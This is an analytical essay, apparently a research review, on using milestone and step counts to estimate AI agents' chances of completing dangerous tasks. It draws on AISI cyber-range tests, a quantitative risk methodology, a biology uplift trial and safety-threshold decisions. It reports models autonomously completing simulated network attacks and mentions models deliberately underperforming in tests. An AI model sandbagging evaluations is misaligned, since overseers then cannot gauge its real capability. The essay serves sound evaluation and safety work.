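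Inside a closed test environment, researchers can copy all of this. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) describes restoring virtual machines (simulated computers) with separate copies of memory and disk, so that one continuation can't affect another. The method in *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) saves the state of two puzzle games directly, but has to restart two other environments and replay the agent's actions. Replay works only if the same actions always have the same results and everything outside the agent can be reset.

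The live internet doesn't meet these conditions. Websites change, people reply to messages, and a service may block an account after the first attempt. An evaluator could save every file and still be unable to restore the agent's situation.

Chemists faced a similar problem with alanine dipeptide in water, but could still measure the committor because their simulation included the water. An evaluator who can't restore the outside world can measure only an average over the conditions the agent happens to meet. Weare and Dinner explain that leaving out variables also makes a system's next step depend on its history, so this average may change with the route the agent took. The analogy therefore works best in a sealed environment, and an evaluator has to argue separately that the results apply outside it.

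### Agents do not return to the start

The phrase "before returning to A" has no direct equivalent for AI agents. A molecule that fails to reach B soon falls back into A, which ends the simulation, but an agent that fails may keep trying, give up or repeat the same steps, and it seldom restores the files to their original condition.

One solution is to define failure explicitly. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) defines the value of a robot's state as the probability of reaching the goal before any of a set of failure states. Mathematically, this is still a committor, with the set of failure states in place of A.

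Another is to set a limit on steps, time or tokens. *Exponential Sample Complexity Separation between Flat and Hierarchical Agentic Theorem Provers* (2026) uses the chance of completing a proof within the number of steps remaining. The remaining budget then becomes part of the state. If an agent needs one more success and each attempt has a 10% chance, it will finish 65% of the time with ten attempts left but only 19% of the time with two. Its milestone count is the same in both cases. When budgets are tight, the count can't determine the committor unless the evaluator also records how much budget remains.

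How the agent may use the budget also matters. In *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), models received part of another model's reasoning. On two sets of hard problems, models that had to answer immediately did poorly unless they received most of that reasoning, while models that could continue reasoning often did better.

Agents do not return to A or from B, which also makes one part of the problem easier. In the two-variable example from chemistry, the average committor halfway was misleading because it included systems coming back from B. Agents always come from the start, so a random sample of the states they reach at a milestone has the right average chance of finishing, even if the individual chances vary widely. A single starting state written by a human has its own chance of finishing, which may be far from that average.

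Some chemical methods don't carry over to AI agents because they assume that the system's motion looks the same forwards and backwards in time, and agents' runs don't have this symmetry. Weare and Dinner note that a popular way of training neural networks to find the committor, based on the committor's average squared slope, relies on this assumption. Estimating a committor by running continuations doesn't require it.

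### Different models and agents that learn

Two models given the same half-finished task may take different routes and have different chances of success. A committor therefore depends on both the state and the system that continues from it. Bachmann and colleagues found that weaker models could solve some problems they previously could not after receiving as little as 20% of a stronger model's reasoning. The partial solution was very useful to both models, but exactly how useful depended on which one continued.

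The same is true in chemistry, where changing the temperature or concentration changes the committor. A good coordinate may still work after such a change, though its values may have to be measured again, as Minh and Sarupria's did for salt at three concentrations. Two AI models may differ far more than two salt solutions, so the salt result shows only that a coordinate can keep working when conditions change. An evaluator would have to test whether a particular set of milestones still works for a different model.

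When a molecule falls back to A, nothing carries over from the attempt, but an agent may save notes and do better next time. The usual solution is to include the notes in the state, so that a second attempt with notes starts from a different state than the first. This keeps the committor well defined, but the evaluator can no longer treat repeated attempts as samples from the same starting point. If training changes the model during the campaign, the evaluator also has to treat it as a new system. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues list improvement across attempts among the reasons their transport assumption may fail.

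### The cost of continuations

Minh and Sarupria used 2,000 simulations to test their coordinate at each concentration. Continuing an agent 2,000 times from the middle of one of METR's longest tasks would cost about $26 million, assuming each continuation costs half the $25,600 budget for a full run. That is several times what METR wanted to spend on its entire evaluation.

Chemists don't have enough computing power to measure the committor everywhere either. In a climate example with six variables, *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions* (2021) notes that a grid with 100 values of each variable would contain a trillion starting points. Researchers instead learn the committor from a limited set of simulations. Peters and Trout's likelihood method needs only one outcome from each state, and evaluators already collect such outcomes when they run an agent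 to the end. Short continuations can also help, because a state's committor must equal the average committor of the states that follow it.

However, a learned estimate may not work on new tasks. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict when guidance could stop, using only measurements from a single run that take little compute. It was accurate enough to be useful on the types of requirement it had been trained on, but did no better than chance on types left out.

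These savings help little if the agent never succeeds. Every measured committor is then zero, and any progress measure fits the results equally well. Even transition path sampling needs one complete path to start from, which chemists can often get by raising the temperature. An evaluator might have a human-written solution, but the agent may be very unlikely to produce it.

Dorman and colleagues could find extreme texts because readability changes gradually, so their program could move towards the extreme in stages. For properties that are almost always absent, they say researchers need a substitute that varies smoothly and correlates well with the rare property. For a dangerous task, that substitute would be a progress measure, but an evaluator who has observed no successes can't check how well it correlates with completing the task.

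## Step counts and full completions in UK cyber-range tests

Published results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, allow a rough check of a progress measure against full completion. AISI counted the steps that AI agents completed in a simulated network attack, both before any model could finish it and after models began to do so.

AISI runs these tests in cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that an agent must attack without help. The Last Ones is a company network with a 32-step attack, and Cooling Tower is an industrial control system with a seven-step attack. In both, the agent starts with access to the network and can follow a route that the designers planted. Zero Energy, whose results AISI published in December 2026, is a better-defended company network with no planted route.

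### From 1.7 steps to a complete attack

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens per run, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run, at any budget, reached step 22.

In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with 100 million tokens per run. The model was the first to complete the whole attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

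| Model | Tokens per run | Average steps (of 32) | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |

Three complete runs raised Mythos Preview's average to 22 steps. They account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps in all ten runs, so the other seven averaged about 18, only about two more than the average for Opus 4.6, which never finished. The best run in the earlier study also reached 22 steps, but it didn't complete the attack. Mythos Preview's average combines failures with complete attacks.

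AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI received later, completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. With samples this small, two sets of ten runs would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time even if both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45%. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 runs, so luck is a less likely explanation for the improvement.

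### How well the step counts predicted completion

The model with the highest average step count was the first to finish, so the step counts ranked the models correctly. The run that reached step 22 was also a warning that a complete attack might be close.

The averages were much less useful for predicting the date of the first complete run, which came in April 2026. At 10 million tokens, the average rose by 8.1 steps in 18 months. It would have reached 32 in 2030 if it had kept rising by the same number of steps each month, or in early 2027 if it had kept growing by the same percentage.

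Both extrapolations give dates that are too late, partly because they estimate when the average will reach 32, and a model can complete some runs long before it completes all of them. They also use results from a small budget, while the first complete runs came from a budget ten times as large. The best runs at the largest budget were more informative for early warning than the average at a small budget.

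The average number of steps completed is also a poor predictor of how often a model will finish. Suppose all 32 steps were equally hard and a run ended at its first failure, as in the hypothetical 20-step task described earlier. An agent that averaged 16 steps would complete the attack about 22% of the time, and one that averaged 22 steps about 46%. The observed rates were zero for Opus 4.6 and 30% for Mythos Preview.

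Ten runs per model are too few to reject this simple calculation, because an agent with a 22% success rate would fail all ten about 8% of the time. But both observed rates are lower than predicted, which would be expected if the later steps were harder than the early ones.

### Counting hours instead of steps

The estimated time a human expert would need also suggests that the later steps are harder. The best run in the earlier study completed 22 of 32 steps, or 69%. The researchers estimated that an expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole attack, so the run covered only 43% of the expert time. That averages about 16 minutes for each of the first 22 steps and about 48 minutes for each of the last ten.

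By the time it tested Mythos Preview, AISI estimated that the whole attack would take an expert 20 hours. The share completed by the best earlier run then depends on which steps account for the extra six hours. It is 30% (6 of 20 hours) if they all belong to the last ten steps, 60% (12 of 20) if they all belong to the first 22, and still 43% if every step takes proportionally longer. Depending on how the steps are weighted, the same run could be described as anywhere from 30% to 69% complete.

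Weighting by hours also gives more credit for finishing. On the 14-hour estimate, Mythos Preview's three complete runs contribute 42 hours of work. Its other seven runs would need to average only 2.6 hours each for the average across all ten to match the 6 hours of the earlier best run. Those seven averaged about 18 steps, so they probably exceeded 2.6 hours, and Mythos Preview would then score higher on hours even though the two results are equal in steps.

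Hours are a better measure than steps of how much expert work an agent has done, but they don't measure how likely it is to finish. AISI and METR both caution that the time a task takes people is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for AI.

### How the token budget changes the count

The number of steps an agent completes depends on how long the evaluator lets it continue. In the seven-model study, agents completed a similar number of additional steps each time the token budget was multiplied by the same factor. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the step count by up to 59%, with no sign of leveling off. A gain of 59% would take Opus 4.6 from 9.8 steps to 15.6, close to the average of 16 that AISI later reported for it at 100 million tokens. The person running the agent can get this improvement without special skill by paying for more tokens.

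Completion is even more sensitive to the budget. AISI found that no model could finish The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens. With only 10 million, Mythos Preview would have had no complete runs, and its step count would have been an evaluator's only evidence that it was close. AISI also points out that a fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first. A model may therefore fail a long task because the budget was too small, rather than because it lacked the ability.

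*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a budget of 100 million tokens was large enough. It compared each model's average progress at half the budget and at the full budget, and counted the curve as having leveled off if the rate of improvement was below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On The Last Ones, one percentage point is about a third of a step.

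Three of the five models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 100 million tokens. The two that had leveled off were the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, the later version of Mythos Preview. The researchers think Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview was already completing a high share of the steps. A flat curve therefore doesn't show whether a model is weak or strong. It may also result from the test setup. For example, the agents learned whether they had completed the whole attack but received no feedback on partial progress.

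Across seven benchmarks in several fields, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally reached higher scores when given large budgets. A small fixed budget can therefore understate the newest models' abilities most and make progress between generations look slower than it is. They recommend reporting results over a wide range of budgets and comparing models at equal budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes work with Irregular, also concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

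Runs with the same token budget can differ greatly in cost. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One Opus 4.6 run cost as much as about 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far per run than Sonnet 4.5, but comparing them at equal token budgets doesn't account for the additional DeepSeek runs the same money would buy.

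### Time horizons and the end of the scale

AISI also measures hacking ability with shorter, self-contained tasks. It uses them to calculate a time horizon like METR's, but at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. METR's tasks also cover a wider range of software work, so the two organizations' horizons can't be compared directly.

AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models tested at different times. It acknowledges that, with this limit and a simple scaffold, the results understate what the models can do.

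In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024. Leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether this was a new, faster trend or a single jump.

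The tasks had become too easy to test this. Only six were estimated to take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. Mythos Preview completed all six in every attempt, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 completed five of them in every attempt, and it completed the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

An evaluator can estimate a model's 80% horizon only with tasks long enough for the model to fail fairly often. If it almost never fails, the results give only a lower bound. AISI therefore reported very wide upper ranges for the two models. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate horizons. The limit made the calculation possible, but the resulting horizons describe models working with far fewer tokens than a determined user could buy.

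The human times are uncertain too. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. It had only a few measured times for the six longest tasks.

Step counts and completions on The Last Ones could still distinguish between models after time horizons had stopped doing so. They also show that success on long individual tasks doesn't guarantee success on a long attack. Mythos Preview completed every task of 8 to 12 hours with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, but even its newer version finished the 20-hour attack in only 6 of 10 runs with up to 100 million tokens. The individual tasks require an agent to find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained system, while a range requires it to carry a plan through dozens of steps and across many machines. AISI left the ranges out of its time-horizon calculations because it had only two.

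### Early steps that hide later ability

A low step count can also result from one early obstacle. In the seven-model study, the most recent models completed an average of only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps in Cooling Tower, and no run got past the third. These results alone don't show that the models were bad at attacking industrial systems.

The first version of Mythos Preview also failed to complete Cooling Tower, but AISI explained that it had got stuck in the parts of the range that use ordinary IT systems. Its failure was therefore weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer version completed the whole range in 3 of 10 runs. At most ten runs reached the industrial part, so the model completed that part in at least 30% of the runs that got there.

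The totals don't show whether the newer version was better at the industrial part or only at reaching it. Suppose an agent passes the IT part in 5% of its runs and always completes the rest. Ten runs from the start would have a 60% chance of never reaching the industrial part, in which case the evaluator would learn nothing about the agent's ability there. A small improvement in the agent's IT skills could then make that ability appear suddenly. Starting some runs after the IT part would have tested the industrial part separately, though with the usual problems of prepared states.

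Early steps can also make a model look stronger than it is. GLM-5.2 needed slightly fewer tokens than any other model to reach step 7 of The Last Ones, and its average progress matched that of Opus 4.6 up to step 11. It then stalled and ended up only about as far along as the older Opus 4.5.

AISI could not tell from the step counts why GLM-5.2 had stalled. The model may have lacked the hacking skill for one step, or been unable to keep a long plan going. The cause matters for predicting further progress, because better knowledge of a single technique might get a model past one hard step but would do little for a model that loses track of its work.

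### Zero Energy

The step counts for The Last Ones measure progress along a route that AISI built into the network, so they can't show whether a model could find a route that nobody built in. AISI built Zero Energy to test this, according to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design.

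In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reports its tests of three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer models succeeded in every completed run, using routes that the designers had not built in.

| Model | Complete solutions | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
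| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. The range had taken five months to design, build and secure. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

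The calculation that gives an upper limit on the success rate after ten failures can also give a lower limit after repeated successes. At one-sided 97.5% confidence, twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least 74% in this range, and eleven in eleven imply at least 72%. AISI didn't need a partial-progress measure to show that these two models could do the task.

A step count would have been more useful for GPT-5.6 Sol, but without a planted route there was no list of steps to count. Irregular's FrontierCyber has the same problem and uses markers and expert review instead. If the designers had listed the steps of the route they thought most likely, routes missing from the list could have biased the count, as they do milestone estimates.

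According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so its failures do not prove that it was incapable. The token budget also mattered for models that succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in every run, using a median of 73.1 million tokens. Its cheapest reported run cost about $50, which would be roughly 22 million tokens if cost was proportional to tokens. With a limit of 10 million tokens, it would probably never have solved the range.

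The models reached these solutions through behavior that AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that they formed hypotheses about the systems, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. A count of completed steps on a planted route could not have predicted this behavior, because an agent can complete such a route with known techniques.

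Several features of the test made success easier than it would be against a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. The network had automated protection but no security team to notice intruders and respond. It was also small, with no cloud systems or real users. This gave the models less to navigate, though Thesis9 points out that it also gave them fewer ways in.

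AISI also misconfigured the network, giving the models more access to internal systems than it intended. They had no login credentials, but in effect they started with a foothold inside the network. The high success rates therefore apply only to the steps after an attacker has broken in. If breaking in from outside succeeded 10% of the time, for example, the full attack could succeed at most 10% of the time, however reliable the later steps were. In the next version of the range, AISI plans to test attacks that start from outside separately from those that start with a foothold.

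Zorz reports that, according to AISI, better scaffolding, larger budgets or human guidance could also have improved the results. AISI therefore describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do.

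## From milestone results to risk estimates

Milestone results describe what an AI model did in a test. A developer or regulator deciding on safeguards needs to know how much harm might follow if people could use the model. Estimating that harm requires information that no test of the model can supply, such as how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage each successful attack would do.

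### From a benchmark score to expected damage

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from the organization SaferAI, sets out one way to combine this information. For attacks of a given kind, the expected damage in a year is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances of passing each step. In an invented example, 20 groups each attempt a five-step attack five times a year. They pass each step half the time, and each successful attack does $2 million of damage. On average, they would succeed 100 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 3.1 times a year and do about $6.3 million of damage.

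The researchers make this estimate twice. For the baseline, they use incident reports and historical data, and assume that attackers make little or no use of AI. For the second estimate, they assume that attackers have a model of a certain ability, and use a progress measure to describe that ability. They rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five, from easy to hard. For each task, they ask experts how likely the attackers would be to pass a given step if this were the hardest task their model could do. A model "can do" a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten, and the researchers assume it can do every easier task as well.

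The progress measure is therefore a model's position in a list of separate tasks ordered by difficulty, as in METR's time horizons, and not a count of milestones within one attack. A model that solves some hard tasks and fails some easy ones has no clear position in this list. The order of the tasks is also uncertain. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack using two benchmarks. They ranked the tasks in one benchmark by how long the fastest human team took. The other benchmark had no reliable difficulty figures, so they combined four rankings made by a language model.

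Expert judgment then turns levels of ability into probabilities. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. In each of two rounds, every expert estimated ten factors at five levels of ability, making 50 estimates. To cover all nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts.

In the ransomware scenario, where model and human estimates could be compared, the model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per success were all 70% lower, the final risk estimate would be 97% lower even with identical success rates. In the actual results, the human experts' estimates of how much AI would increase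 the risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the model's. Better milestone tests could do little to reduce this disagreement, because most of it concerned things that such tests don't measure.

The SaferAI researchers ran a small check on the baseline figures. They altered three of 12 probabilities before sending them to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This shows that the reviewer could spot wrong figures for attacks without AI, which have a historical record. There is no comparable record for attacks that use a hypothetical model. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

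The method can include several routes to the same goal. If two independent routes succeed 10% and 20% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%. But for simplicity, the researchers set the contribution of unlisted routes to zero, though they acknowledge that such routes exist. This biases the estimate downwards, as it does in the milestone method. Dividing a step more finely can make the problem worse, because experts can consider every way into a network when they judge whether a group would get in, but not when they judge each part of one particular route.

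### When stage errors compound

Suppose the evaluator in the invented example understates each of the five success rates by 20%, giving 40% instead of 50%. The estimated chance of success is then about a third (0.8⁵) of the true chance. The estimate of expected damage falls from $6.3 million to about $2 million, although no single rate looks badly wrong. Overstating each rate by 20% would make the estimate about 2.5 times the true value.

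Errors partly cancel if they are independent and go in both directions. Suppose each of the five rates is equally likely to be too low or too high by a factor of 1.25. The final estimate is then off by a factor of 1.25 in 63% of cases, about 2 in 31%, and about 3 in the remaining 6%. If one cause pushes all five rates the same way, the estimate is always off by a factor of about 3.

The gap between these cases grows with the number of stages. With 20 stages, the estimate is within a factor of 2.5 of the true value about three quarters of the time if errors of this size are independent, but it is off by a factor of 87 if the stages share the same error.

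Stages often share causes of failure. For example, a weak scaffold or a small token budget can lower an agent's success rate at every stage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes poor elicitation, including AI models that deliberately underperform in tests, as a likely "massive common cause of underestimation" across all its risk models. According to the paper, the probability of poor elicitation would probably influence the results more than any other parameter if researchers included it.

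Some shared errors cancel when the evaluator compares the risk estimates with and without AI. If an expert underestimates the chance of completing a step by the same proportion in both cases, the ratio is still correct. The estimate of a model's contribution to the risk can therefore be more reliable than the estimate of the total risk. Errors from poor elicitation don't cancel, because they lower only the estimate with AI.

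Uncertainty shared by several steps also makes the product too low, much as a hidden condition shared by several milestones does. Suppose an evaluator thinks an attacker's success rate is equally likely to be 30% at all five steps or 70% at all five. Multiplying the average rate of 50% across five steps gives 3.1%. But the chance of success is 0.2% in one case and 16.8% in the other, which averages 8.5%, nearly three times as high. To avoid part of this error, Murray and colleagues draw all the values for one simulated outcome from the same expert, so that an optimist's estimates stay together. But they draw each factor separately from that expert's range, so the simulation can still leave out uncertainty that affects several steps at once.

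In their scenario about espionage by a highly capable state, the estimated risk was lower with the best AI of late 2025 than with no AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5, standing in for the experts, had judged that AI tools might get in the way slightly, and the resulting small decreases in several factors compounded when multiplied. Its ranges were also narrower than those in the baseline, which cut off the high values and lowered the average further. The apparent reduction in risk may therefore come from how the model expressed its uncertainty.

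The researchers also saved effort by not estimating AI's effect on steps that attackers already pass at least 85% of the time. Raising the pass rate of one step from 85% to 100% increases the overall chance of success by only 18%, but doing so for five steps could more than double it.

### The Active Site laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial by the research organization Active Site that recorded both intermediate and final success. The trial tested people rather than AI agents, so it measured how much language models helped novices, not what the models could do by themselves. The 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, worked for eight weeks with either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and language models (77). The tasks used harmless materials but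 together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who graded the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks. Five people in the internet group achieved this and four in the group with models.

| Task | Milestone reached: internet / with models | Ratio (95% interval) | Task completed: internet / with models | Ratio (95% interval) |
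|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture (core) | 64.5% / 75.3% | 1.17 (0.95–1.46) | 55.3% / 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 23.7% / 28.6% | 1.21 (0.71–2.06) | 18.4% / 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 13.2% / 13.0% | 0.99 (0.44–2.19) | 11.8% / 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 9.2% / 18.2% | 1.97 (0.87–4.55) | 6.6% / 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
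| All three core tasks | | | 6.6% / 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Every interval includes 1, so none of these results shows a clear difference. The interval for the main outcome is especially wide, and the models might have done anything from reducing the completion rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

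The intermediate results looked better for the models. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks in the table into 22 smaller steps, and the completion rate was higher in the group with models for every step except the last one in molecular cloning. A statistical model of how far each person got gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that language models helped.

Twenty-one out of 22 is weaker evidence than it sounds. The steps in a task are sequential, so a group in which more people start the task is likely to stay ahead at later steps even if the models give no further help. The same people also attempted all the tasks, so results on different tasks aren't independent either. The statistical model assumes that language models improve the odds by the same factor at every step of a task, but in molecular cloning the advantage disappeared at the end. In the group with language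 models, 22 people reached the cloning milestone and 12 of them finished, compared with 18 and 14 in the internet group. With numbers this small, the reversal could be chance, but it shows that a lead at a milestone may not become a lead in completion.

The virus production milestone had a different flaw. The published rates imply that at least four people with access to models completed the task without reaching the milestone, since 14 completed the task and only 10 reached the milestone. An evaluator who treated the milestone as necessary would have counted those four as failures. Hong and colleagues replaced the milestone with a less demanding check when they analyzed smaller steps.

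The trial also shows that multiplying stage success rates can underestimate how many people complete every stage. Multiplying the three core completion rates gives 1.2% for the internet group and 2.0% for the group with models, but the actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. This is partly because only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production, so multiplying by the cell culture rate counts that requirement twice. Leaving out the cell culture rate raises the products to 2.2% and 2.8%, which are still too low. The rest of the gap arises because the same people tended to succeed at both of the other tasks. In the internet group, 5 of the 14 people who completed molecular cloning also completed virus production (36%), compared with 12% of the whole group.

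The group with models also had the higher product, although slightly fewer of its members completed all three tasks. SaferAI's method avoids this particular error because experts estimate the chance of passing each step given success at the previous one.

Hong and colleagues later pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, partly because so few people had finished. They conclude that step-by-step measures can reveal effects that final success rates miss. The trial supports this for the early steps, but provides much less evidence about whether the extra progress would eventually have led to more completions.

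Tests outside the laboratory have shown much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy on such tasks differs from finishing laboratory work, so the two ratios aren't directly comparable. An evaluator who applied the 4.16 ratio to each laboratory stage would predict a very large increase in completions, which the Active Site trial did not find.

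Neither result sets an upper limit on what AI could contribute. The trial tested models from mid-2025 with novice users and gave them a working laboratory. Participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst case.

### Partial results in safety thresholds

A capability threshold requires a yes-or-no answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, applied two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, which crosses the lower threshold. Anthropic also judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns replacing the rare experts needed to develop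 new weapons.

Another result in the same document fell into neither category. Anthropic tested how well a version of the model without safeguards could run influence campaigns, and the score was in the range it associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. But the test had apparently become so easy that it no longer distinguished between models, and the people being influenced were simulated. Anthropic therefore classed the result as inconclusive. This is reasonable if the test can't show whether the model has reached the threshold, but the developer then has to decide about safeguards on other grounds.

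According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the version of Anthropic's policy adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. Evidence that a model can do part of a dangerous task fits more easily into such an assessment, but the assessment is harder for outsiders to check because no fixed score commits the developer to act.

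A developer can also compare a new model with one it has already assessed. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 noted that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk (the risk that a model itself acts harmfully). For this kind of argument, progress scores only have to rank the two models correctly and don't have to be convertible into probabilities. The argument can still fail if the weaker model is better at the one step that had limited the stronger model, or if the developer's assessment of the stronger model was wrong.

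Developers can focus on such steps directly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a framework by Rodriguez and colleagues for identifying bottlenecks, the steps that take at least 10% of the resources an attack requires, and measuring how much AI reduces the resources those steps take, so faster progress through easy steps has little effect on the result. The framework depends on identifying the right bottlenecks, and a model may find a route that avoids them.

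### False reassurance and false alarm

A dangerous model can get a low score, and so give false reassurance, because the milestones leave out a route, the agent's scaffold is weak, or the token budget is too small, as AISI's cyber-range tests showed. A high score is a false alarm if the model gets credit for early steps but can't finish, or if success in the test doesn't carry over to the real world.

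Under a simple rule for comparing the two errors, a developer adds safeguards whenever the harm they are expected to prevent exceeds their cost. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 billion and safeguards that would certainly prevent it cost $100 million. The safeguards are worth adding if the chance of the catastrophe is above 1%. If the true chance is 2% but the evaluator understates the probability of success at each of five stages by 20%, the estimate is 0.66%, and the developer wrongly leaves the safeguards out.

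The argument for tolerating false alarms is that more severe harms justify acting at lower probabilities, and that developers can correct a false alarm later. For example, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% because too many of them were harmless. It continued to block work in areas such as virology and toxicology. But nobody can undo a deadly attack, and a developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them.

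Anthropic made this choice explicitly for cybersecurity. Because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking than its predecessors, the company kept a wide safety margin and accepted that this would block some harmless requests. It gives vetted users fewer restrictions through Mythos 5.1, which makes the wide margin less of an obstacle for people with a legitimate need.

People who want fewer false alarms point out that safeguards burden every user, while the harm they guard against may never happen. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi complained that Fable 5 handed a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions to a weaker model. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, although the two have identical weights, because cybersecurity safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks. Blocked users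 may include researchers working on vaccines or fixing software, so a false alarm can make people less safe.

Experts can also overestimate how much AI helps. Before the Active Site trial, a survey of specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of people with language models would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without. The actual rates were 5.2% with models and 6.6% without. A developer that had set its safeguards by that forecast would have been responding to a benefit that the trial didn't detect, though the trial was too small to rule out a benefit.

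For severe and irreversible harms, the case for tolerating false alarms seems stronger when the response is temporary and imposes little burden, as is often true of further testing. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends spending testing effort where it could change the estimated risk most, so an ambiguous milestone score could justify more runs even if it doesn't justify blocking thousands of users.

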